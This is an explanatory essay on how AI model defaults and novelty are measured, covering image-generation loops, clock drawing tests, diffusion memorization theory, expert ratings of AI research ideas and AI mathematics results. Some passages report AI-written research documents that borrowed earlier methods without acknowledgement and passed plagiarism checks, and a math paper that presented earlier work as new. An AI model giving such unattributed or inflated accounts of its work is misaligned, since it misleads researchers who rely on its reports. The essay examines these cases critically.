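Default outputs reveal even less about competence. GPT-OSS rarely wrote about law, but Kwon and Zou point out that a legal question supplies context that an empty opening lacks, so the model may have legal knowledge it didn't use. A model can also write about a subject often without being competent in it. Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus rate the difficulty of the programming texts, but not the correctness of the solutions. Establishing competence requires a test with questions from the subject and a way to mark the answers.

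Comparisons between models are more reliable. If two models receive the same openings with the same sampling settings and one writes about religion a hundred times as often, their defaults differ. This difference may help identify which model wrote a collection of texts. It doesn't show which model has learned more about religion or had more text about it in its pretraining corpus, because post-training also shapes the defaults.

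These limits carry over to any OOD detector that uses a model's default outputs as its reference distribution. Only 2.9% of the 750 responses about time mentioned a glacier. A detector set to flag the rarest 5% of ideas would probably flag the glacier metaphor, even though current models produce it without special prompting.

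## What image models produce by default and where they fail

Image generators also have defaults, which appear in the details that a prompt leaves open. A picture of a clock, for example, has to show some particular time even if the prompt doesn't specify one.

### A loop of pictures and descriptions

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an image generator, drew a picture from a short text. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, described the picture in at most 50 words, and SDXL drew the next picture from that description. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

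Hintze and colleagues started with 100 one-sentence scenes, which a search program had made as different from each other as it could. They ran each scene at seven LLaVA temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3 in steps of 0.2, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal, then moved to people reading in a library, which then became a luxurious room with a red colour scheme.

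At every temperature, the final descriptions were almost as far from the original ones (a cosine distance of 0.85 to 0.87) as the starting scenes were from each other (about 0.90). The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, at 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

Hintze and colleagues then grouped the 700 final descriptions into twelve clusters:

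- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- Gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- food and domestic scenes
- palaces
- villages and countryside
- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

They call the result "visual elevator music", but their description of the final images as nearly identical is too strong for a list that includes both football and cathedrals. The figure of twelve is also uncertain. When they clustered each temperature separately, they found 15 to 20 clusters in each set of 100 descriptions. The full set can't contain fewer kinds of scene than one of its parts, so the count depends partly on the clustering method, as it did for the metaphors about time. The evidence is stronger for the recurrence of lighthouses and grand interiors from unrelated starting points than for any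 exact number of motifs.

Hintze and colleagues tested whether the result was specific to these two models by pairing four image generators with four describers and running each of the sixteen pairs 40 times. The images again converged on generic motifs, with slight differences between pairs. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the description changed per round, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. The generator could still influence where a run ends, because two generators could change the description by the same amount per round but lead to different motifs.

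They also let some runs continue for 1,000 rounds but didn't analyse them systematically. The image reached after 100 rounds usually kept coming back. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, a press summary of the study, some runs suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

### What the loop measures

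A 50-word description leaves out nearly all the detail in a picture. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, it can hold at most about 660 bits, while an uncompressed 512 × 512 colour image takes up about 6.3 million. SDXL fills in the rest from its defaults, and LLaVA's next description mentions only some of these new details. If that description leaves out a bicycle in the background, the next picture will probably not contain one.

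Small losses of this kind can dominate the outcome even if both models do well in any single round. Suppose a bicycle scene turns into a lighthouse in 5% of rounds, and a lighthouse turns into a bicycle scene in 0.2%. The pair then preserves the bicycle 95% of the time. But the long-run share of lighthouses is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.002) ≈ 96%

and a run that starts with a bicycle has about the same chance of showing a lighthouse after 100 rounds. It then keeps the lighthouse for 500 rounds on average before switching back. This would look like the runs of 1,000 rounds, although it is only an illustration with two scenes.

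The result of a run therefore reflects both models. A motif can become common because SDXL tends to draw it, because LLaVA tends to mention it, or because both models pass it on reliably. The instructions may also have encouraged the storms and dramatic lighting, since Hintze and colleagues told LLaVA to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms". They considered longer descriptions but found that their distance measure could not fairly compare texts of different lengths.

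Hintze attributes most of the convergence to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph. If both models had perfectly learned the same joint distribution of pictures and descriptions, the loop would be a form of Gibbs sampling, and in the long run it would produce each scene, including the rare ones, as often as that distribution does. If lighthouses still appeared more often than in the training data, that would point to another cause, such as the sampling settings or a mismatch between the models. Hintze and colleagues did not compare the loop's output with the training data, so their results don't show how much of the convergence comes from the data and how much the models add.

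*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that started from face photographs grouped by emotion. The similarity between successive images generally rose above 0.75 from the second round onwards, which shows that the loop quickly becomes stable. This stability isn't evidence that different runs converge, because a loop that preserved every picture perfectly would also produce similar successive images.

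### Clocks that show ten past ten

To find out whether a model can produce something unusual, researchers have to ask for it directly. Clocks are a good test because advertisements nearly always show them at 10:10 and anyone can check the position of the hands.

*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested the 20 current models on a commercial image platform in October 2026. Three versions of the prompt asked for a picture of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The first gave the times in digits, the second described where each hand should point, and the third added a simple drawing of the three dials to that description. A control version requested no time.

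| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description plus drawing | 75% | 2% |

The last row leaves out two models that don't accept such a drawing. On the other 18, digits succeeded in 38% of images, so the drawing still roughly doubled the success rate.

These averages combine models with very different accuracy. With digits, 43% of individual clocks were correct. If each clock had been right or wrong independently at that rate, all three would have been correct in about 8% of images, but the actual figure was 34%. Most of the successes came from a few models that nearly always draw the requested time. The table shows six of the twenty models.

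| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time given | Correct images, digits | Correct images, words | Correct images, drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen Image 3.0 Pro | 27 of 27 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
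| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

Some image models can now draw a clock at an unusual time, though many current ones still can't do it from text. The table also distinguishes what models draw by default from what they can be made to draw. Seedream 5 Pro almost always chose 10:10 when no time was specified, yet drew every requested time when Cazzaniga gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely chose 10:10 but never got all three clocks right from text. MAI Image 2.5 seemed unable to draw anything except 10:10 from text, but made no mistakes once it received a drawing. Testing it only with text prompts would have wrongly suggested that it couldn't draw other times.

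Two AI models read the clocks without being shown the times requested in the prompts, and their readings agreed for 96% of the clocks. A third AI model and Cazzaniga settled the rest. Nobody has yet checked a random sample of the matching readings by hand. Nine images per image model are also too few for precise comparisons. Repeating the test on a second platform gave similar results for the twelve image models available on both.

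The drawing may also have helped by making the clocks simpler, because some models copied its plain style. But in six images from an earlier trial, the model printed the requested time on the dial as text and left the hands at 10:10, which suggests that the difficulty is in translating the request into hand positions.

Older models did much worse. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested Flux.1 and three versions of Stable Diffusion (2.1, 3.5 and SDXL). Fewer than 1% of the clocks these models drew had both hands within 6° of the requested position. The models also failed about 80% of the time when asked for a particular fraction of a round object such as a pizza, often drawing the whole object or an ordinary slice.

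Güzelant and colleagues then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 angles instead of words. They represented each angle θ by the pair (sin θ, cos θ), so that 359° and 1° are close together. They trained a small network to turn these pairs into tokens for the prompt, along with small additions to the image generator. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78% on clocks, depending on who or what read them, and to 89.5% on fractions. So this kind of model can learn to draw unusual times. But the training included clocks at all hours, so the result doesn't show that the original model could have drawn them with a better prompt.

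### Full wine glasses and other rare scenes

A wine glass filled to the brim is a better-known example, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, a company blog post from July 2025, compares example images from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flux, GPT-4o and Stable Diffusion. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) includes a cup of coffee "filled to the brim" among prompts that closed models failed on. These selected examples don't give a failure rate, and models have changed since 2025, so they are not good evidence that current models fail to produce a full wine glass.

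Studies of other subjects suggest that rarity alone doesn't explain such errors. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) found that models often draw the wrong thing when a concept is rare, especially if a closely related concept is common in the training data. This fits both examples, since a full wine glass closely resembles a half-full one and a clock at 2:35 closely resembles one at 10:10. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes failures on objects with unusual properties to a "common knowledge bias". *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists possible but unlikely scenes among 27 types of failure in six image models.

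The 2023 study also found a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. These image generators start from random noise, and the study used a few reference photographs to search for starting noise that led to the right object. This often worked, which means the model could draw these objects but rarely did so from an ordinary random start. Images of extremely rare objects were still poor.

### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

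Most of the models in these experiments are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They can produce new images, which is puzzling because the mathematics implies that a model that learned this task perfectly never would.

To create training examples, a program mixes each training image y with random Gaussian noise η:

x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · η

When a is 1, x is the original image, and when a is 0, it is pure noise. The network takes x as input and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at a = 0 and uses the network's predictions to move x step by step to a = 1.

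The direction of each step depends on the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noisy images:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The score points in the direction in which the probability of x increases fastest. It equals the average noise in x multiplied by −1/√(1 − a), so a network that predicts the noise as well as possible has learned the score.

If the training set is finite, we can write this ideal score exactly. The noisy versions of one training image yᵢ form a Gaussian cloud around √a·yᵢ, and p is the average of these clouds. The score is then

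s(x) = 1/(1 − a) · Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√a·yᵢ − x)

Each term in brackets is an arrow from the current image x to √a·yᵢ, which is training image yᵢ shrunk slightly towards zero. The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that x came from image i. It is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a·yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)), so nearby training images get much more weight than distant ones.

As x moves closer to one training image, the weight of that image grows and pulls x closer still. Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set contains only the values −1 and +1. If x is 0.2, the weight of +1 is 64% when a is 0.5 and almost 100% when a is 0.99. By the end of the process, x has reached one of the two training values. The same happens with any number of images and pixels, so a model that has learned the ideal score exactly can only reproduce its training set.

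In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) conclude that any originality must come from a network's failure to learn the ideal score, which is the best fit to the finite training set. The true distribution of photographs also includes photographs outside that set, so a network that fits the set less well may describe the true distribution better.

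A model with the ideal score would treat every new photograph as impossible, even an ordinary picture of a dog. A model can treat new photographs as familiar only if its score departs from the ideal, and the direction of that departure determines which photographs it treats as familiar.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the departure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common architecture for processing images. The first is locality, meaning the network updates each pixel using only a limited neighbourhood around it. The second is translation symmetry, meaning the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

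They then worked out the best approximation to the ideal score for a network with these properties. With translation symmetry alone, the model could only produce shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, different parts of a picture could come from different training images, but each part would have to stay in its original position. With both, the formula for a pixel u becomes

s(x)ᵤ = 1/(1 − a) · Σ_q w_q · (√a·q₀ − xᵤ)

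The sum now covers every patch q in the training images instead of every whole image. The centre pixel of q is q₀, and the weight w_q depends on how closely the neighbourhood of u resembles q. Distant parts of the picture are matched to patches separately, so the result is a mosaic of pieces from many training images.

The simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. The ideal score can only reproduce these two. If the score for each pixel instead depends only on its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, each pixel in a finished image only has to match the majority colour of that neighbourhood. (Neighbourhoods wrap around at the edges.) Vertical stripes meet this condition if each is at least two pixels wide. In an image 32 pixels wide, such stripes alone allow about 4.9 million pictures.

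Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the final images. They report r², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula accounts for. For one convolutional architecture, a ResNet, the median r² was 0.94 on handwritten digits, 0.90 on clothing, 0.90 on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.96 on celebrity faces. The formula predicts individual images, including ones that look nothing like any training example.

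The theory also reproduces a familiar error. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula produced them from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, the neighbourhoods were less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture could become a leg regardless of how many legs there already were.

The theory's neighbourhoods shrink during generation, and Kamb and Ganguli chose their size at each stage to match the trained networks. The images were also small, and the networks had no text prompts and no attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. When they applied the formula to a CIFAR-10 model with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the ideal score's 0.48. The model often seemed to form a coherent object from part of the mosaic that the formula predicted.

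This only partly explains the clocks. Every small patch of a clock at 2:35 is familiar, since it contains a piece of a hand, a numeral or an empty part of the dial. A preference for 10:10 could arise early in the process, when neighbourhoods are large enough to contain most of a clock face. But a theory without text prompts can't explain why a request for 2:35 doesn't override that preference.

### When diffusion models memorize

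Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, so researchers have tried to identify what determines whether a model copies or produces something new. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) points to the training process, which acts as implicit regularization by discouraging an exact fit to the training data without an explicit rule against one.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) varied the architecture instead. They trained several versions of a U-Net, the standard convolutional network for this task, on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Pooling layers shrink the image inside the network, so adding one lets each output pixel depend on a larger area of the input.

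| Version of the network | Generated images |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic faces, not identical to any in the training set |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (less capacity in each layer) | Blurred faces |
| Different treatment of the image edges | Images that ignore where parts of a face belong |

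Levine and Weiss argue from these results that neither the statistics of the training data nor locality alone explains novelty. All five networks had the same training data, and the standard network and the last two versions produce different images even though they cover equally large areas. Locality still matters, since changing the number of pooling layers had a large effect, but other properties matter too. The results therefore add to Kamb and Ganguli's account more than they contradict it. The evidence consists mainly of sample images from small training sets, and Levine and Weiss don't report how often each version copied.

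A linear network can learn only the mean and covariance of the training data, so it provably generates samples from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance. For the training values −1 and +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. The linear network would therefore generate values from a standard Gaussian, whose density is highest at 0, and about 38% of them would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no training data. A network with the ideal score for the same training values would generate only −1 and +1.

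Copying is also a matter of degree. One of their more flexible models, trained on the same kind of celebrity photographs, produced some images that closely resembled training faces and some that were entirely new. In another experiment, they passed the image through a narrow layer inside the network. A layer of 1,000 units, the same as the number of training images, produced exact copies, while layers of 500 and 100 units did not.

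The images a diffusion model typically produces therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data, which complicates using them as a reference distribution. Blurred faces are normal outputs of the U-Net with fewer channels, but they are unlike any of its training photographs. The U-Net with four pooling layers would almost never generate a sharp photograph of a new person, even though such a photograph resembles the ones it was trained on. Even an operator who had all the training images could not predict which new images a model will produce without also knowing how its network processes images.

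## How to decide whether a generated idea is new

A generated face can differ from every training photograph and still be an ordinary face. Whether we call it new depends on what we compare it with and how alike two pictures must be to count as the same. To claim that an idea is new, we also need a set of ideas to compare it with and a standard for when two ideas count as the same, and changing either one can change whether the idea counts as new.

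### Unseen plans made of familiar steps

Suppose every plan is a sequence of ten steps chosen from 1,000 familiar ones, and steps can repeat. There are 1,000^10 = 10^30 such plans. If eight billion people had each written down a different plan every second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about a third of one per cent of them. Almost every plan is therefore unseen, even though all its steps are familiar.

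Most of these plans make no sense, such as icing a cake before baking it. But even if only one in a trillion is sensible, that leaves 10^18, a million times as many as a corpus of a trillion plans could contain.

We get a different result if we compare parts of plans. For the table, we assume a corpus of a trillion randomly assembled plans and count runs of consecutive steps.

| Steps in a run | Possible runs | Runs in the corpus | Share of possible runs that never occur |
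|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 | Practically none |
| 3 | 10^9 | 8 × 10^12 | Practically none |
| 4 | 10^12 | 7 × 10^12 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 10^15 | 6 × 10^12 | 99.4% |
| 10 (whole plan) | 10^30 | 10^12 | Practically all |

Almost every run of four steps in a fresh plan already appears in the corpus, but almost no run of five does. Using a coarser measure of sameness also changes how new a plan looks. If we sort the 1,000 steps into ten types of equal size and treat plans as the same when their steps have the same types in the same order, there are only 10^10 different plans, and the corpus contains each of them about a hundred times. So we can infer very little about the originality of a model's plan from the fact that nobody wrote it before.

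### Five senses of "new"

| An idea is new in | Compared with | It counts as old if |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A stated corpus | The same runs of words occur there |
| Meaning | A stated set of known ideas | Its embedding is close to theirs |
| Its author's experience | What the author already knew | The author had met it before |
| History | Everything anyone has thought of | Anybody had it earlier |
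| The eyes of experts | What the experts remember and expect | They recognise it |

The usual measure of new wording is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that don't occur in the corpus. If the corpus contains "time is a river that carries us all", then five of the six three-word runs in "time is a stream that bears us all" are new, although the idea is the same. Conversely, inserting the word "not" can turn a famous conjecture into its negation while leaving nearly all the n-grams unchanged.

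Embedding distance handles paraphrase better, but we still have to choose how to measure an idea's distance from a set of known ideas. Suppose the set contains two ideas whose vectors are at right angles, and distance is one minus the cosine similarity. An exact copy of one idea is at distance 0 from it and 1 from the other, so its average distance is 0.5. An idea halfway between the two is at distance 0.29 from each, so the average rates the copy as more novel. Distance to the nearest known idea reverses this ranking, which is more sensible.

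The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out Pythagoras' theorem alone is creative only in the psychological sense. Deciding whether an idea is new to a language model means comparing it with the model's training data, its prompt and anything it has looked up, but outsiders can rarely inspect all three.

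### Distance from a list of common ideas

Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) state their comparison sets explicitly in *IDEAFix*. They gave five language models 81 short design briefs, such as one for an irrigation system. Variants of each brief added an adjective that was either typical of the subject or surprising. They combined these briefs with 25 prompts that asked for many solutions. Two prompts were plain controls, and most of the others followed established creativity methods.

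In the study, an idea's "novelty" is its embedding distance from the ideas that the control prompts produced when the brief had no adjective. Its "rarity" is its distance from the ideas the same model produced under all the prompts. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of ideas.

| Model | Novelty | Rarity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.556 | 0.294 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.509 | 0.226 | 0.403 |
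| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.481 | 0.273 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.463 | 0.238 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.206 | 0.431 |

Qwen comes second for novelty but fourth for rarity and last for diversity. The special prompts may have moved its ideas away from the control answers but towards one another. The first two columns use the same outputs and type of distance, so the change in ranking comes from the comparison set.

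Adding surprising adjectives to the briefs raised both novelty and rarity. But the control ideas answered briefs without adjectives, so an answer that merely takes up the adjective will also be further from them, even if the solution is unoriginal. Short prompts that asked for wild or unconventional ideas generally did better than prompts based on elaborate methods. Even so, Carichon and colleagues found that different models still gave similar answers, which leaned heavily towards digital technology.

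None of these comparison sets contains anything people have invented. A high score shows that an idea differs from what models produce without special guidance, but the idea could still be in an old product catalogue.

### Research ideas that experts rated as novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, relied on human experts instead. They recruited 49 natural language processing researchers and paid each $300 to write a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors through better prompting. They also offered a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best proposals. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a proposal on the same topic for each human one.

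The system retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. For a further set, one of the researchers chose the best ideas from the same pool by hand. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that reviewers could not tell their origin from the prose. 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10.

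| | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, chosen by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' advantage in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues used reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. However, the human proposals were not their writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI ideas were the top-ranked ones from a large pool. The AI system's selected ideas therefore seemed more novel than fairly typical ideas from experts working to a ten-day deadline.

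Those winners came from a pool of 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were left after Si and colleagues removed duplicates. The pool was this repetitive even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea exceeded 0.8, a threshold they chose by inspecting pairs.

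This rule could exaggerate the repetition, because each idea has many chances to match another by accident. Suppose 1% of pairs of different ideas have a similarity score above the threshold. An idea compared with 200 different ones then has an 87% chance of at least one false match. The true number of distinct ideas may therefore be above 200, though probably still far below 4,000.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The experts compared each proposal with the research they remembered, while the duplicate count came from comparing it with the model's other answers. A model can repeat a small set of ideas that experts have not seen. If a thousand researchers used the same system, many of them would receive the same ideas, which would soon stop seeming new.

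Expert ratings are also noisy. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and measured how often the groups agreed on which ideas ranked near the top and which near the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers agreed 71.9% of the time on submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference where they see finished papers.

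In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then randomly assigned the human and AI ideas to 43 expert researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher than the AI ideas. The AI ideas may still have been new, since an idea can be both new and bad. A proposal may surprise a reviewer because people who know the practical details would not have suggested it.

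### Looking for the earlier paper

Reviewers who judge a proposal from memory will miss some earlier work. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an existing paper to explain why a proposal was not novel, but finding such papers was not the reviewers' main task. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work similar to 50 research documents written by language models.

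The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. None of these documents acknowledged its source. They also passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that generated them, because the old ideas were in new wording. In separate experiments, automated detectors did poorly at catching ideas that a language model had deliberately plagiarised.

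People told to look for similarity may find it too readily, so a rate for human proposals judged the same way would help in interpreting the 24%. But the search could also have missed sources. Finding no earlier source doesn't prove that an idea is new, so historical novelty is much harder to establish than its absence, which a single earlier paper can prove.

### Open problems in mathematics

A common claim is that language models cannot go beyond their training data. Mathematics offers a good test, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can check proposed solutions. Many tests have used questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website.

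The first widely publicised claim of success, in October 2025, was wrong. OpenAI's Kevin Weil said that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to the online briefing *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and no new proofs, and Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site lists a problem as open when Bloom knows of no solution, so the solutions were new only relative to what one well-informed person knew. Finding them was still useful, because a specialist had overlooked them.

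There is good evidence that the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 was both historically new and surprising to experts. Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an unreleased OpenAI model showed that the number can exceed that limit. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called the solution "spectacular". eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

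### New theorems from earlier ideas

Whether a theorem is new is a separate question from whether its proof contains new ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally described the problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes a disagreement among specialists about two of the results. One result improves the best known limit on how densely balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented it as OpenAI's own. Miller considers this plagiarism.

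The other result concerns groups, which are algebraic structures that describe symmetry, among other things. Mathematicians had long wondered whether all groups are "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate them in a particular way. Astra proved that at least one group is not. The key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, but Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

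Both theorems were historically new results because nobody had published either before, but some of the central ideas were already known. OpenAI corrected its description of the problems' history. Boden would call the soficity proof combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Her other two types are exploratory creativity, which searches within an established way of thinking, and transformational creativity, which changes that way of thinking.

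Formal verification doesn't settle such disputes. OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But as SiliconANGLE points out, mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. A Lean proof also doesn't show who first thought of the argument.

### A list of problems fixed in advance

To support a claim that an idea is historically new, it helps to list the unsolved problems before testing the models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 conjectures. Bloom chose those he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems on his site that were open in August 2026. He also reviewed AI's translations of them into Lean, a formal language.

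Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A separate program accepted only Lean proofs of the exact conjecture or its negation.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The computation for all attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. A model may also fail because a proof takes so much work to formalise. The unit distance proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean.

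The evidence that these solutions are historically new is strong. Bloom had no record of a solution when he chose the problems, the models' training ended before anyone published one, and a program checked the proofs. A forgotten paper might still contain a solution, as happened in 2025, but this is less likely for problems selected for their importance, because more people have studied them. Epoch left it to mathematicians to assess whether the ideas in the proofs are also original.

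A result can be historically new, in that nobody has published it before, and still be routine for the model that produces it. Across all of Epoch's runs, Astra disproved problem 74 in six of six attempts and proved problem 126 in four of four. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* similarly reports that after GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem from a different collection of open problems, three other models could also solve it at least some of the time.

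### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The article also reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts.

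Most of the results came from one procedure, which used an average of about three hours of computation per result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including a write-up of work on the Riemann zeta function that people edited for readability. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point.

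A Lean proof is good evidence that a result is correct if the formal statement is right. The claim that these results were previously unknown comes mostly from OpenAI, and specialists have not yet compared most of the proofs with earlier work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company promised better citations in future releases, which would make this comparison easier.

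By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on Bloom's list, many of them through this release. The list provides independent support for part of the collection, because someone outside OpenAI had recorded in advance that those problems had no known solution.

### What the mathematics says about training data

The claim that models cannot leave their training data has several meanings, and at least two of them are false. The example of the ten-step plans shows that models don't only repeat texts they have seen, since almost any long output is new. The unit distance result and Astra's solutions to problems from Bloom's list show that models can also establish things people did not know.

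A stronger claim is that models only recombine known ideas. Carichon and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that models struggle to produce transformational ideas. Their evidence for this is weak because it consists of embedding distances between short design proposals from models that were no longer the best in 2026. Scientific American's account of the soficity proof fits the claim better, since it describes the model as assembling existing pieces.

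The claim that models only recombine known pieces is hard to test until someone specifies how large the pieces are. If they can be as small as single logical steps, every human or machine proof recombines known ones. If they must be larger, such as the central argument of a published paper, the claim could be false, and specialists would have to trace the ideas in many proofs to find out. The results of 2026 therefore refute the weaker readings of the claim but don't show whether models can produce a transformational idea.

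### An enzyme system that was known but unpublished

Mathematicians can at least compare a theorem with published theorems, but judging whether an idea is new can depend heavily on unpublished knowledge, as the dispute over an enzyme discovery shows. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced on September 23 that its model had discovered the system with "only high-level direction" from scientists.

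Anthropic's team asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). One agent noticed a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory tests that cells copy the array into distinct short RNAs, but they don't yet know what the system does.

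Goel notes that researchers had already identified the enzyme itself. The claimed novelty was the array and an accompanying protein.

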